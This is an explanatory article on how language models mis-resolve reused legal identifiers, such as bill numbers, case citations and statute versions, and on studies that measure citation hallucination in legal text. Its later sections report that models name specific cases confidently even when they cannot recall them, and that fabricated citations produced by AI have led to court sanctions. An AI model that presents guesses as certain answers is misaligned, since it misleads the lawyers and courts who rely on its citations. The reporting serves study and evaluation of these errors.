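# How language models resolve reused identifiers and ambiguous references in legal and legislative text

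## How can one bill number, citation or statute name refer to several documents?

Lawyers, legislators and journalists refer to legal documents by identifiers, which are numbers, citations or names such as "H.R. 1" for a bill in the US House of Representatives, "576 U.S. 644" for a US Supreme Court decision, and "the Family and Medical Leave Act" for a statute. The document the writer means is the referent, and each occurrence of a reference in a text or a question is a mention. Two mentions of one identifier can have different referents. For example, "H.R. 1" refers to a tax bill in a newspaper from December 2017 and to a bill about voting and campaign finance in one from March 2021.

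Legislatures, courts and publishers often reuse identifiers. Human readers work out which document is meant from context, such as a newspaper's date or the court in which a lawyer is arguing. Questions typed to a language model often lack that context, but the model still tends to pick one document and answer confidently. Researchers have measured the resulting errors mostly for US case citations. They have less evidence on versions of statutes and very little on bare bill numbers.

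A language model writes by repeatedly computing, from the text so far, a probability for every possible next word or word fragment and choosing one. When it answers from memory, it uses only the question and its parameters, which are numerical weights set by training on a large body of text. These weights contain no index that lists every bill numbered "H.R. 1", so the model continues the question with wording that its training makes probable, and that wording usually describes one particular bill. With retrieval, a separate program first searches a collection of documents, such as a database of court opinions, and adds the passages it finds to the model's input. The answer can then be based on a real text, but that text can still be the wrong one, since a search for "H.R. 1" across several Congresses returns several bills, from which one must be chosen.

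### Three failures that are easy to confuse

A fabricated citation is one that matches no real document. One example is "1 U.S. 200", which has the form of a Supreme Court citation but matches no case. It comes from Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API*, the manual for a service that checks citations against a large public database of US court opinions.

A wrong-referent error occurs when a model matches a reference to a real document other than the one intended. For example, a user asks what the H.R. 1 of 2025 did to Medicaid, and the model accurately describes the H.R. 1 of 2017, perhaps with a working link to the official text. Every statement in the answer might pass a fact-check, even though the answer is about the wrong law.

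Some references can't be resolved from their words alone. The documents that a mention could refer to, given what is known, form its candidate set, and for "H.R. 1" with no other details, that set is large. Answering about the newest H.R. 1 may well be a sensible guess, but a model makes a mistake if its answer doesn't indicate that it is guessing, even if it picks the bill the person wanted.

Free Law Project (2024) launched its citation lookup service as a guardrail for people who use AI to write legal text. The service flags both invalid and ambiguous citations, but a lookup alone cannot detect a valid citation to the wrong document. Someone has to compare the document with what the writer was discussing.

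### Bill numbers start again

Congress numbers its bills in the order members introduce them and restarts at 1 with each new Congress, every two years. This rule covers House bills (H.R.), Senate bills (S.) and the joint resolutions of both chambers, according to the Government Publishing Office's *Congressional Bills* on GovInfo. A bill that has not become law when its Congress ends dies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Legislative History* (2025), and a sponsor who wants to try again must reintroduce it in the next Congress.

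The reuse extends beyond a few famous low numbers. According to BYU (2023), a university library's guide to finding bills, the House had already reached H.R. 1055 by February 17, 2023, about six weeks into the 118th Congress. LegiScan's *US Congress Legislature* counts 17,823 measures of all types introduced in the 117th Congress and 19,315 in the 118th, so the two have thousands of bill numbers in common.

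H.R. 1 is the best-known example of a reused bill number, partly because parties use it to compete for attention. In recent Congresses the House has reserved H.R. 1 through H.R. 10 for the majority's leadership, and the Congressional Research Service's *Introducing a House Bill or Resolution* (2019) notes that such "message" bills often represent a party's top priorities. ThinkAdvisor's *House Republicans’ top priority, H.R. 1, still an empty shell* (2015) mentions the Family and Medical Leave Act, the No Child Left Behind Act and the proposals of the September 11 Commission as earlier bills with the number. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* page for H.R. 1 covers the Congresses from 2009 to 2024, and the 119th Congress has since had its own H.R. 1.

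| Congress | What H.R. 1 was about | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| 111th (2009–10) | Economic stimulus after the financial crisis | Public Law 111-5 |
| 112th (2011–12) | Government funding for 2011, later disaster relief | Not enacted |
| 113th (2013–14) | Tax reform | Not enacted |
| 114th (2015–16) | Nothing: a placeholder, "Reserved for the Speaker" | Not enacted |
| 115th (2017–18) | Taxes | Public Law 115-97 |
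| 116th (2019–20) | Voting, political spending and ethics | Passed the House only |
| 117th (2021–22) | Voting, political spending and ethics | Passed the House only |
| 118th (2023–24) | Energy production and permitting | Passed the House only |
| 119th (2025–26) | Taxes, spending and the debt limit | Public Law 119-21 |

The description "H.R. 1, the tax bill" rules out the election bills and the energy bill, but it still fits the law of December 22, 2017, the law of July 4, 2025, and arguably the Tax Reform Act of 2014. Adding "the one Trump signed" does not distinguish the two laws, because President Trump signed both. The official summaries do not distinguish them either. The 2017 summary describes the bill as reducing tax rates, and the one in GovInfo's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2025) begins with "This act reduces taxes".

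Even the formal titles are nearly the same. Both laws went through budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget legislation by simple majority. The full title in GovInfo's *Public Law 119-21* (2025) is an act "to provide for reconciliation pursuant to title II" of a budget resolution, while the title in GovInfo's *Public Law 115-97* (2017) refers to "titles II and V" of an earlier one. The 2025 text also refers to Public Law 115-97, so a search for the older law by its number also returns the newer one.

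Sometimes the reuse is deliberate. A member who reintroduces a bill can ask for its old number, and sponsors of tax plans have asked for H.R. 1040, after the 1040 income tax form. According to the Congressional Research Service, similarly worded flat-tax bills had carried that number since the 109th Congress (2005–06), and other kinds of tax plan had it before that. A reader who guesses that "H.R. 1040" is about a flat tax will often be right about the subject, but still won't know which Congress's text the writer meant.

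One text can also appear under several numbers. From 1968 to 1978 the House limited each measure to 25 cosponsors, and members got around the limit by introducing the same text again under a new number so that more colleagues could sign on. Identical wording therefore does not prove that two references are to the same measure.

State legislatures add fifty more series. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* page for Illinois Senate Bill 3368 lists nine bills of that number, one in each General Assembly (the two-year Illinois legislature) from the 96th to the 104th:

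| General Assembly | What SB 3368 would do |
|---|---|
| 96th (2009–10) | Make a technical change to the Public Utilities Act |
| 97th (2011–12) | Create Alzheimer's awareness license plates |
| 98th (2013–14) | Make a technical change to the State Fire Marshal Act |
| 99th (2015–16) | Change identification-card rules for people leaving custody |
| 100th (2017–18) | Fund the State Police Merit Board with $3,432,900 |
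| 101st (2019–20) | Make a technical change to the Governmental Ethics Act |
| 102nd (2021–22) | Make a technical change to the Pension Code |
| 103rd (2023–24) | Set rules on minors' fitness to stand trial |
| 104th (2025–26) | Make companies answerable for what their chatbots tell people |

Only the identification-card bill became law, so "Illinois SB 3368" probably means that bill in a question about what the law requires, but the chatbot bill in a question about current debates. Four of the nine bills also have nearly identical descriptions. For example, the 2013 and 2019 bills both make "a technical change in a Section concerning the short title" of unrelated acts, which gives a program that matches bills by description little information to distinguish them.

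### The same letters in different notations

The letters in a bill number also vary by publisher. The US House writes "H.R." for its bills and "H.Res." for its simple resolutions, which deal with the House's own business and do not make law. In most state legislatures, R stands for resolution. LegiScan, which tracks Congress and the states in one database, follows the majority usage. Its *Bill Number Madness* warns users that Congress's H.R. 1 is filed there as HB1, while HR1 is House Resolution 1.

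Many programs remove spaces and full stops before searching. This turns the official "H.R. 1" into "HR1", which identifies a different document on LegiScan. Both notations appear in LegiScan's entry for the energy bill of 2023, which lists a related measure, "HR260", with the description "Providing for consideration of the bill (H.R. 1)". HR260 is a resolution and H.R. 1 is a bill, but only the punctuation distinguishes their prefixes.

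Congress alone produces several types of document that can share the number 1. ProQuest's *Publication Numbering System*, a help page for users of a commercial database, distinguishes H.R. 1 from S. 1, H.Res. 1, H.J.Res. 1, H.Con.Res. 1 and House Report 104-1. It concludes that a researcher needs the number of the Congress, the publication number and the type of publication to locate a document.

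States number their bills in different ways. Florida gives House bills odd numbers and Senate bills even ones. North Dakota omits the letters and uses the first digit of a four-digit number to show the chamber and type, so 1577 is a House bill and 4038 is a Senate concurrent resolution. The District of Columbia includes the number of the council's session, so B20-0023 is a bill from the twentieth session. This prevents ambiguity when numbering restarts. Federal public laws similarly include the number of the Congress, as in "Public Law 119-21", but federal bill numbers such as "H.R. 1" do not.

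### Versions and titles

Even the Congress, bill type and number together identify only a legislative proceeding, during which the bill's text can change. The Government Publishing Office has codes for more than fifty versions, from "introduced" through "reported" (by a committee) and "engrossed" (as one chamber passed it) to "enrolled" (the final text that both chambers passed). One of these versions, the engrossed amendment, often replaces the whole text of a measure with text that may be entirely different. ProQuest's *Citing Bills* therefore tells researchers to treat each version as a separate document and to cite its version number and date.

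H.R. 1 of the 112th Congress is an extreme example of one bill number referring to different texts. Representative Harold Rogers introduced it in February 2011, and an archived page of U.S. Congress' *Bill Summary & Status* still lists it as the Full-Year Continuing Appropriations Act, 2011. Nearly two years later, the Senate replaced its contents with a relief package for damage from Hurricane Sandy. The print of December 28, 2012, U.S. Congress' *An Act Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2012), opens with an instruction to strike everything after the enacting clause and insert the new text. Someone who asks about "H.R. 1 of the 112th Congress" has given the Congress, the chamber and the number, but could still mean either a funding bill for the whole government or a disaster relief bill.

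Titles are no safer than numbers. The Senate passed the package, H.R. 1, by 62 votes to 32, but the House let it lapse. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Action on the FY2013 Disaster Supplemental*, the next Congress enacted a different bill, H.R. 152, as Public Law 113-2. LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2013) gives the title of H.R. 152 as "Disaster Relief Appropriations Act, 2013", and LegiScan has the identical title for the failed H.R. 1.

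A short title is the name a bill gives itself in a sentence beginning "This Act may be cited as". Two legislatures can choose the same one. Drafters like names whose initials spell an encouraging word, and the supply of such words is limited. New York's RAISE Act is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, which regulates developers of large AI models. The federal RAISE Act of 2017, the Reforming American Immigration for Strong Employment Act, was a Senate bill to reduce legal immigration that did not pass. A question about "the RAISE Act" may include clues to which one is meant, such as the word "visa", but if it asks only when the Act takes effect, the reader has to guess.

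People can go on using a short title after it has been removed from a bill. Section 1 of the tax and spending bill that the House passed in 2025, U.S. Congress' *One Big Beautiful Bill Act*, gave the bill that name. Before the Senate vote, Minority Leader Chuck Schumer objected to three lines on the first page. Fox News' *Schumer forces name change of Trump's 'big, beautiful bill' before Senate approval* reports that he invoked the Byrd Rule, which keeps matters without budgetary effect out of reconciliation bills, and that the name was removed. Section 1 of the enrolled text, U.S. Congress' *H.R. 1* (2025), is a table of contents.

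So the enacted law has no short title, and writers use different names for it. The official summary still uses the old name as its heading. MACPAC's *Summary of P.L. 119-21*, from the federal commission that advises Congress on Medicaid, calls it the 2025 Budget Reconciliation Act. The 2017 tax law has a similar history. The bill as introduced, in GovInfo's *Tax Cuts and Jobs Act* (2017), had the name most people still use, but the official record of the enacted law has only the long title about reconciliation. A search limited to enacted short titles would miss both laws, which are among the most discussed tax laws of the past decade.

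### Sections that move or change

References to statutes usually point to a section, and section numbers can change between versions of a bill. The thrifty food plan, the model budget on which federal food benefits depend, was in section 10001 of the House-passed version of H.R. 1 in 2025 but is in section 10101 of the enrolled bill. The provision on standard utility allowances moved from section 10004 to section 10103, so the new number is not always the old one plus 100. An article from May 2025 that cites "section 10004 of H.R. 1" for that provision was correct when it appeared, but a reader who looks for section 10004 in the law will not find the provision there.

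Once a law is in force, most of its provisions become part of the United States Code, which arranges federal statutes by subject. A code citation such as "26 U.S.C. § 63" gives the title (26, the Internal Revenue Code) and the section, but Congress can change the text there. Section 63 contains the standard deduction, the amount that taxpayers may subtract from their income without listing expenses. Both the 2017 law and the 2025 law amended it. The right answer to "What is the standard deduction under section 63?" therefore depends on the tax year, although the citation stays the same.

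Renumbering puts an old provision under a new identifier. In 2014 the editors of the U.S. Code moved federal campaign finance law from title 2 to title 52 without changing its substance. Older court opinions cite title 2, so a model trained on them can reproduce a citation that was correct when written but no longer leads to the provision in the current code.

### What is in a case citation

Citations to court decisions are more elaborate, and the extra parts do some work. Martin (2013), in *Introduction to Basic Legal Citation*, describes legal citation as a standard language for referring to authorities precisely enough that others can follow the reference, without filling the page. The model citation in Suffolk University's *Bluebook Guide for Law Students* has most of the pieces:

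United States v. Legault, 323 F. Supp. 2d 217 (D. Mass. 2004)

The names are those of the parties. "F. Supp. 2d" is the second series of the Federal Supplement, a reporter, which is a publication that collects the opinions of certain courts. Clearinghouse's *Citations* explains that 323 is the volume and 217 is the page on which the opinion begins. The parentheses contain the court (the federal trial court for Massachusetts) and the year. To point to a particular passage, a writer adds a further page number, the pincite, after the first. In "Marbury v. Madison, 5 U.S. (1 Cranch) 137, 177–79 (1803)", an example from Mitchell Hamline's *Bluebook Citation* (2015), the opinion starts at page 137 and the passage is on pages 177 to 179.

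Writers omit the court from a citation when the reporter already implies it. The U.S. Reports contain only Supreme Court decisions, and Northeastern University's *Bluebook Citation* says the same of the Massachusetts Reports and that state's highest court. The Federal Supplement covers trial courts across the country, so a reader can find the right page from "323 F. Supp. 2d 217" but can't tell from the citation which court issued the decision.

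The name, numbers and year in a full citation should all identify the same decision, so a disagreement among them indicates an error. "Marbury v. Madison, 576 U.S. 644" would be a case name mismatch, because the name belongs to one real case and the numbers to another, *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 decision on same-sex marriage. The citation alone does not make clear which case the writer meant. A check that looked up only the numbers would find a real opinion and miss the error.

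Any one part of a citation can fail to identify a decision on its own, and the name is the least reliable part. The federal government is a party to a huge number of cases, and *United States v. Jones* is the name of both a 2012 Supreme Court decision on GPS tracking and an 1883 one on payment for land. A single dispute can also produce several decisions under one name. Martin's example is *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid*, a copyright case in which the Supreme Court's 1989 decision (490 U.S. 730) affirmed an earlier appeals court decision (846 F.2d 1485). New Zealand's courts sometimes number the judgments in long-running litigation, and the New Zealand Law Foundation's style guide includes a judgment numbered "No 47" from the collapse of the Equiticorp companies.

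Citations by volume, reporter and page are much less ambiguous, but they identify a place in a printed book, and more than one decision can begin on the same page. This happens especially with brief orders. For example, *Baker v. Nelson*, a one-sentence dismissal from 1972, is at 409 U.S. 810, a page in a list of such orders. Free Law Project gives shared pages as one reason its lookup may return several decisions for a single citation. Reporter abbreviations can also be ambiguous. The "H." in "1 H. 150" could refer to any of three series.

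Early volumes of Supreme Court reports have two numbers. Before the reports became a government series, they were named after the men who compiled them. William Cranch's first volume is also volume 5 of the U.S. Reports, "6 Cranch" is volume 10, and "6 Wheat.", for Henry Wheaton, is volume 19. Someone who drops the compiler's name but keeps the compiler's volume number will look in the wrong volume.

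Many decisions also have more than one correct citation because several publishers print them. The database heading that Martin reproduces for the *Reid* case lists eight, including 109 S. Ct. 2166 and 104 L. Ed. 2d 811. These parallel citations do not make a reference ambiguous, but they make it harder to tell whether two references are to the same decision, since a program that compares citations character by character will count *Reid* as eight decisions.

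The heading also has a docket number, No. 88-293. A court assigns this number to a proceeding when it opens the file, long before any opinion exists. Each court numbers its own proceedings, so identifying one takes both the docket number and the court's name. Midpage's *Get opinions*, the manual of a commercial case-law service, tells users to supply both and notes that the lookup may still return several opinions. A majority opinion and a dissent in the same case share a docket number, as do an early ruling on a motion and the final judgment, which can be years apart.

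Some courts avoid this problem by assigning citations themselves, independent of any publisher's volumes. Louisiana's Supreme Court began doing so in 1994 (Martin, 2025, *Open and Timely Public Access*). New Zealand's "[2005] NZSC 18", for example, consists of the year, the court and a running number. Decisions printed on the same page therefore get different citations, and the year distinguishes decisions that have the same running number.

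### Short forms

After the first full reference, legal writers use short forms. "Id." means the authority cited immediately before, "supra" refers to an earlier full citation, and "the Act" means whichever act the text has introduced under that label. A short form's referent depends on the surrounding text, so editing that text can change the referent. If a lawyer inserts a new citation between a case and the "Id." that followed it, the unchanged "Id." now refers to the new citation.

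"The Act" can refer to a law other than the one a document is about. LegiScan's summary of the 2009 stimulus bill says that a provision amends "the Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008 (the Act)", so "the Act" in the following sentences means the 2008 bank rescue law. Even a careful reader who hasn't seen that definition will probably take "the Act" to mean the stimulus bill. This can easily happen with retrieval, where the search program often passes on only a few paragraphs of a document and leaves out the one with the full name.

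### What makes each identifier unique

The information needed to identify the right document depends on the kind of identifier. For a bill number, it is mostly when and where the bill was introduced, and for a short-form citation, it is the earlier text.

| Identifier | Example | What a reader needs besides it |
|---|---|---|
| Federal bill number | H.R. 1 | The Congress, or the year of introduction; for a particular text, also the version and its date |
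| State bill number | SB 3368 | The state and the legislative session; for a particular text, also the version |
| Bill number without punctuation | HR1 | The notation in use (bill or resolution), then the same details as for any bill |
| Public law number | Public Law 119-21 | Nothing more to identify the law, since the number includes the Congress |
| Short title | RAISE Act | The jurisdiction, and the public law number or the bill number with its session |
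| Section of a bill | Section 10004 of H.R. 1 | The Congress and the version of the bill |
| Section of a code | 26 U.S.C. § 63 | The date for which the reader wants the law; for an old citation, also any later renumbering |
| Case name | United States v. Jones | Volume, reporter and page, or else the court, date and docket number |
| Volume, reporter and page | 409 U.S. 810 | The case name or docket number if decisions share the page; the reporter's full name if its abbreviation is ambiguous |
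| Docket number | No. 88-293 | The court, and the date and type of the opinion |
| Short form | Id., supra, "the Act" | The earlier full reference on which it depends |

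## How often do models cite the wrong case?

Researchers can test a model's case citations by looking up each citation number and checking that it belongs to the named case. In a test of eight versions of ChatGPT, between about 1% and 25% of citations failed, depending on the version. These rates combine fabricated citations with mismatched case names, and the researchers did not publish a separate rate for either. The rates also exclude citations whose parts all match but that refer to the wrong case.

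### Eight versions of ChatGPT

For *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) collected court filings that contained false citations written by AI, worked out prompts that could have produced them, and gave the same 92 prompts to each version of ChatGPT. One prompt was for an objection to a magistrate judge's recommendation against waiving a plaintiff's court fees. It included the facts that the plaintiff was a part-time substitute teacher and had overdue bills, along with an instruction to cite relevant cases.

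The answers contained more than 8,000 case citations. The researchers checked them in CourtListener, Free Law Project's public database, and in Westlaw, a subscription database. They counted a citation as hallucinated, or made up by the model, if it matched no real case or if its case name differed from the one Westlaw lists for that citation number.

GPT-3.5, the oldest model in the test, hallucinated about 25% of its citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best release of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025. Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between GPT-5.1 and the best GPT-4o release (p = 0.001), according to a bootstrap test, which recalculates the rates on many random resamples of the data.

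Newer versions also put more citations in each document, so the same error rate produces more errors per document on average. In a document with 20 citations, an error rate of 1.23% means a 22% chance of at least one bad citation, and a rate of 6.57% means a 74% chance. These figures assume that errors are independent. If errors cluster, fewer documents will have any, but those that do will have more.

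The kind of case the models cited also changed. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark decisions, and the median case it cited had more than 500 later citations. For GPT-4o, the median was as low as 105. A little-known case may fit the user's argument better than a famous one, but it takes longer to check. Obscurity doesn't seem to explain the errors by itself, since the GPT-4o family had the lowest error rates even though the cases it cited were the least cited.

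The figures apply to a fairly narrow set of models and requests. The models tested range from gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 to gpt-5.1-2025-11-13, and each was at some point the default for free ChatGPT users, according to the May 2026 draft by Liu and colleagues. The prompts come from disputes in which AI had already produced bad citations, so they may be harder than the average legal request.

### Which case does a mismatched citation refer to?

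One of the hallucinated citations in the paper is "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348, 352–53 (2d Cir. 1993)". In Westlaw, 995 F.2d 348 is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* A reader who wants to correct the citation has to decide which case it was supposed to be.

The citation number matches *Malcolm*, as do the court and year, since *Malcolm* is also a Second Circuit decision from 1993. But *Malcolm* is about whether a court could try dozens of asbestos claims together, so it is little help in an argument about a grand jury.

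Many decisions are called *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* or something very similar, because grand juries work in secret and courts often give these disputes generic titles. The court and year narrow the candidates, but could still leave several decisions or none.

A reader could also ignore the name and number and look for a decision that supports the sentence before the citation. This might produce a better brief, but it replaces the citation without identifying the decision the original referred to.

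A person who miscites a case usually had a particular case in mind. One brief that Liu and colleagues examined, written before lawyers had these tools, cites *Vela v. City of Houston* at 216 F.3d 659, but the correct volume is 276. The lawyer evidently meant *Vela* and mistyped a digit. A language model's wrong citation may not refer to any case. The model wrote a likely name followed by a likely number, and the user had asked only for "relevant cases", so the request doesn't identify a particular case either.

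Other mismatches are easier to resolve. In *Bevins v. Colgate-Palmolive*, a lawyer cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with a docket number, a Pennsylvania court, a date in March 2019 and the Westlaw number 2019 WL 1396975. That Westlaw number belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, which a federal court in New York decided one day later. Everything else in the citation identifies *Tinch*, so a reader can reasonably treat the Westlaw number as the mistake.

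A mismatch between a citation's name and number doesn't prove that a model confused two real cases. In the ChatGPT test, a citation failed if its name differed from Westlaw's name for the number, whether or not the name belonged to a real case. If a model invented both the name and the number, the citation would still count as a mismatch if the number happened to match a real decision. Even a separate rate for mismatches would therefore include some fabricated citations.

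### Five kinds of citation error

From court filings, Liu and colleagues derived five categories of error, and a single citation can have more than one of them.

| Error | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | No real case matches it | "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)" |
| Case name mismatch | The name and the number belong to different real cases | *Tinch* with the Westlaw number of *Dolberry* |
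| Incorrect pincite | The case is right, but the cited page does not support the quotation or claim | "830 F.3d at 511" instead of 514 |
| Verbatim misquote | The quoted words do not appear in the case | A line about courts' power "to police themselves", attributed to *Chambers v. NASCO* |
| Content misrepresentation | The case does not support the claim | *Blackwell v. Eskin* cited for a rule about defamation that it does not contain |

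Liu, Stammbach and Henderson explain in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that a database lookup can find the first two kinds of error. Someone has to read the opinion to find the other three. The error rates for ChatGPT cover only the first two kinds, so the researchers describe them as a lower bound.

Wrong-referent errors do not have a category of their own. If the name and number disagree, the error is a case name mismatch. But suppose a brief should cite the Supreme Court's decision in *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid*, and the model gives the name and number of the earlier appeals court decision. The name and number agree, so the citation passes the lookup. If the appeals court didn't say what the brief claims, the error is a content misrepresentation. If it did, the citation is still to the wrong decision but fits none of the five categories.

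The paper separately counts 158 non-existent citations and 189 mismatches in one set. The set comes from a benchmark for error-detection software, and the researchers planted nearly all the errors themselves, so the counts don't measure how often models make each kind.

### Recovering citations from memory

The ChatGPT test let models choose which cases to cite. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) sets a harder task, in which the right answer is a particular list of cases. The researchers used language models to turn 1,000 US court opinions from the past decade into questions a lawyer might ask, and took the correct answers from the opinions. They then put 23,646 questions to 21 models without access to search.

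| Task | What the model has to do | Questions | Range of scores (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation retrieval | List the cases that the court cited, given a description of a similar problem | 4,899 | 0.06–6.80 |
| Citation completion | Do the same when the question already gives two to four of the citations | 4,899 | 0.83–6.35 |
| Error detection | Say whether a citation in a paragraph is wrong, and correct it | 5,474 | 41.08–75.59 |
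| Case matching | Name the case behind a set of facts with the names removed | 1,997 | 34.62–74.00 |
| Case verification | Say whether a cited case is the right one for a legal point, and correct it if not | 6,377 | 67.04–96.07 |

No model reached 7 out of 100 on either of the first two tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, scored highest on both. SaulLM-54B, a model trained specifically on legal text, was the best at error detection but scored only about 4 on retrieval and completion.

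The scores for retrieval and completion combine precision, which is the share of the model's citations that are on the court's list, with recall, which is the share of the court's list that the model found. If a model gives p citations, the court's list has g, and m of them match, the score is:

100 × 2m / (p + g)

For example, a model scores 8 if it gives five citations and only one of them is on a court's list of 20. That is higher than any model's average.

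A model with a low score may therefore have given some correct citations, and some of its other citations may be wrong only by the benchmark's definition. One question concerns a passenger in New Jersey whose car the police searched without a warrant after a traffic stop. The court's list has more than a dozen citations. A model could sensibly suggest *Brendlin v. California*, in which the US Supreme Court held that a passenger may challenge a traffic stop, but it would get credit only if the New Jersey court had also cited that case.

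Parallel citations cause a similar problem. The list for a New Hampshire question includes *Rodriguez v. United States* as "135 S. Ct. 1609", its citation in the Supreme Court Reporter. The same decision is at 575 U.S. 348 in the official reports. The scoring compares citation text, so a model that gave only the official citation would receive no credit for the right case.

In the study by Chen and colleagues, reviewers sorted a sample of unmatched citations into four groups: non-existent cases, garbled citations to real cases, real cases that did not answer the question, and real cases that might be relevant but were not on the court's list. Counts for these groups would approximate the rate of wrong-referent errors, but the paper doesn't report them.

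### The Misleading Answer Rate

A model that cannot recover a citation could admit this or name a case anyway. To measure how often models do the second, Chen and colleagues defined a Misleading Answer Rate (MAR) for retrieval, completion and case matching:

MAR = (answers that score 40 or less and name a specific case or citation) / (all answers that score 40 or less)

A MAR of 95% means that in 95 of every 100 low-scoring answers, the model named at least one specific authority. The rate was above 94% for every model except OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, at 89.24%, among the 21 tested. In a smaller experiment, telling models not to guess lowered the rate for some of them but did not make their citations more accurate.

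The finding that models rarely decline to answer is convincing because it holds for models of very different sizes and from different companies. The label "misleading" is less well supported. If a model gives five citations and all five are on a court's list of 20, its score is exactly 40, so the answer counts as misleading even though the court relied on every citation. In retrieval and completion, almost every answer scores below 40, so the MAR is close to a count of answers that contain any citation.

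The case-matching scores are much higher than the retrieval scores, but they also need to be read with care because wrong answers earned points. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, graded the answers from 0 to 5 and was told to give 2 points for naming the wrong case and 0 for naming none, as in "I don't know". Of the 21 models, 18 scored between 34 and 44 out of 100, close to the 40 that a model would get by naming the wrong case every time.

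Error detection has a similar baseline. A model that flagged an error in every paragraph and never corrected one properly would score 40, and 16 of the models scored between 41 and 48.

In case verification, the wording of the question can reveal the answer. The researchers made the false examples by replacing only the case named in the paragraph's final sentence. Their sample question describes what the Utah Supreme Court decided in *Estate of Womack*, then asks whether the user can cite a Kansas case about a hospital for the same principle. A model can answer correctly by noticing that the two names differ, without knowing either case. This may be why Mistral-7B, a small model that scored under 3 on retrieval, had the highest verification score, 96.07. Chen and colleagues conclude that models are better at checking citations than at producing them, which may well be true, but these scores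 are weak evidence for it.

### From a citation to its contents

The opposite task, starting with a citation and asking what the case says, is closer to what happens when someone types a reference into a chatbot. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh, Suzgun and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of this kind. It tested models with specific questions about randomly chosen federal cases, ranging from who wrote an opinion to whether two cases conflict. Each of three models was asked more than 200,000 questions, according to Stanford's AI institute, HAI. ChatGPT 3.5 hallucinated 69% of the time and Llama 2, an open model from Meta, 88%. These models are now several generations old, so the rates are mainly of historical interest.

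One of the tasks is still informative because it gave the model a case's reporter citation and year and asked for the main holding, the legal rule that the court settled. Dahl and colleagues graded these answers by asking twice and checking whether the two replies agreed. Liu and colleagues later took one answer for each of 300 cases, choosing consistent answers where they could, and compared them with Westlaw. Only 42 were correct, although 115 had passed the consistency check, so at least 73 answers were consistent but wrong.

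A model can thus repeatedly connect a citation to the same wrong content, and a user who asks again to check will be falsely reassured. The labels record only whether each answer was right, so it isn't clear how many of the 258 wrong answers were wrong-referent errors. Some may have accurately described the holding of another real case, and others may have described a rule that no court ever adopted.

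### What courts have caught

Court records give some idea of how common the problem is outside experiments. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, maintains a database of such decisions called *AI Hallucination Cases*. For a case to be included, a court must usually have found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, and an accusation by the other side is not enough.

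The database had 2,184 cases on October 10, 2026, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) gives a total of 2,203, including 1,264 from 2026. Most cases involve people without a lawyer, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). A separate count, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), reached 100 in October 2026, but it includes both suspected and confirmed cases.

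These totals can't be turned into error rates, because nobody knows how many filings people wrote with AI or how many bad citations went unnoticed. Some of the growth since 2023 must come from wider use of AI, and some may come from judges and opposing lawyers checking more carefully.

In 933 of the 2,203 matters, or 42%, someone cited a real authority for a claim that it does not support. This is not a count of wrong-referent errors. In *Jakes v. Youngblood*, for example, a lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin*, with the correct number, for a rule about what a plaintiff must show in a defamation case. The opinion contains no such rule, so the lawyer appears to have cited the right document but described it wrongly. The lawyer who cited *Tinch* with the number of *Dolberry*, by contrast, gave an identifier for the wrong document.

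The two can be hard to tell apart. Another Pennsylvania decision may contain the rule about defamation, in which case the citation should have been to that one. A judge has little reason to find out, since the citation fails either way.

The categories that courts and trackers use don't help much in counting citations to the wrong case. Judges readily recognize fake cases and fake quotations, but other problems tend to be grouped together as "inaccuracies", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, lists the types in Charlotin's database as fabricated cases, false quotations, misrepresentations and reliance on overturned cases. A real case cited with another case's number could reasonably count as either fabrication or misrepresentation.

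### Newer models

The studies that had models write citations tested no models released after 2025. The newest version of ChatGPT in the Princeton test is GPT-5.1, and the newest models in LegalCiteBench are from the generation of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini. Errors rose between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, which is a reason not to assume that later models make fewer. But the error rate has changed unevenly across versions, so a comparison of two is also weak evidence that later models will make more.

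Demir tested several models from late 2026 on a related but easier task. Each question is an excerpt from a court opinion with the description of a cited case's holding removed, and the model chooses the missing description from five options. The best of the six text-generating models, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, was right 88.2% of the time. Demir also replaced the correct description in 1,670 of the 5,314 questions and added a "none of these" option. Gemini 3.8 Flash still chose a wrong description in 37.8% of the altered questions. GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, did so most often, in 85.6% of them.

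Demir chose mostly inexpensive models and set them to do as little step-by-step reasoning as possible, so the strongest systems of late 2026 might do better. The test also supplies the passage and the possible answers, so a model can do well by matching legal language without remembering that 995 F.2d 348 is an asbestos case.

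## How often do models pick the wrong bill, statute or version?

A statute can have many successive texts under one name. The most direct measurement of how often models choose the wrong one comes from China, where the best models named the version in force on a given date about 60% of the time. Tests on German and French law also found that models often miss older versions. No one seems to have measured how often models pick the wrong bill when given only its number.

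### Naming the version in force

*LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on nine tasks about time in Chinese law. In one task, each of 452 questions gave a statute's name and a date, and the model had to name the version in force on that date.

One question is about China's Arbitration Law as it stood on March 2, 1998. The correct answer is "Arbitration Law of the People's Republic of China", because the instructions were to use the bare name for the original version and add a label, such as "2009 Amendment", for later ones.

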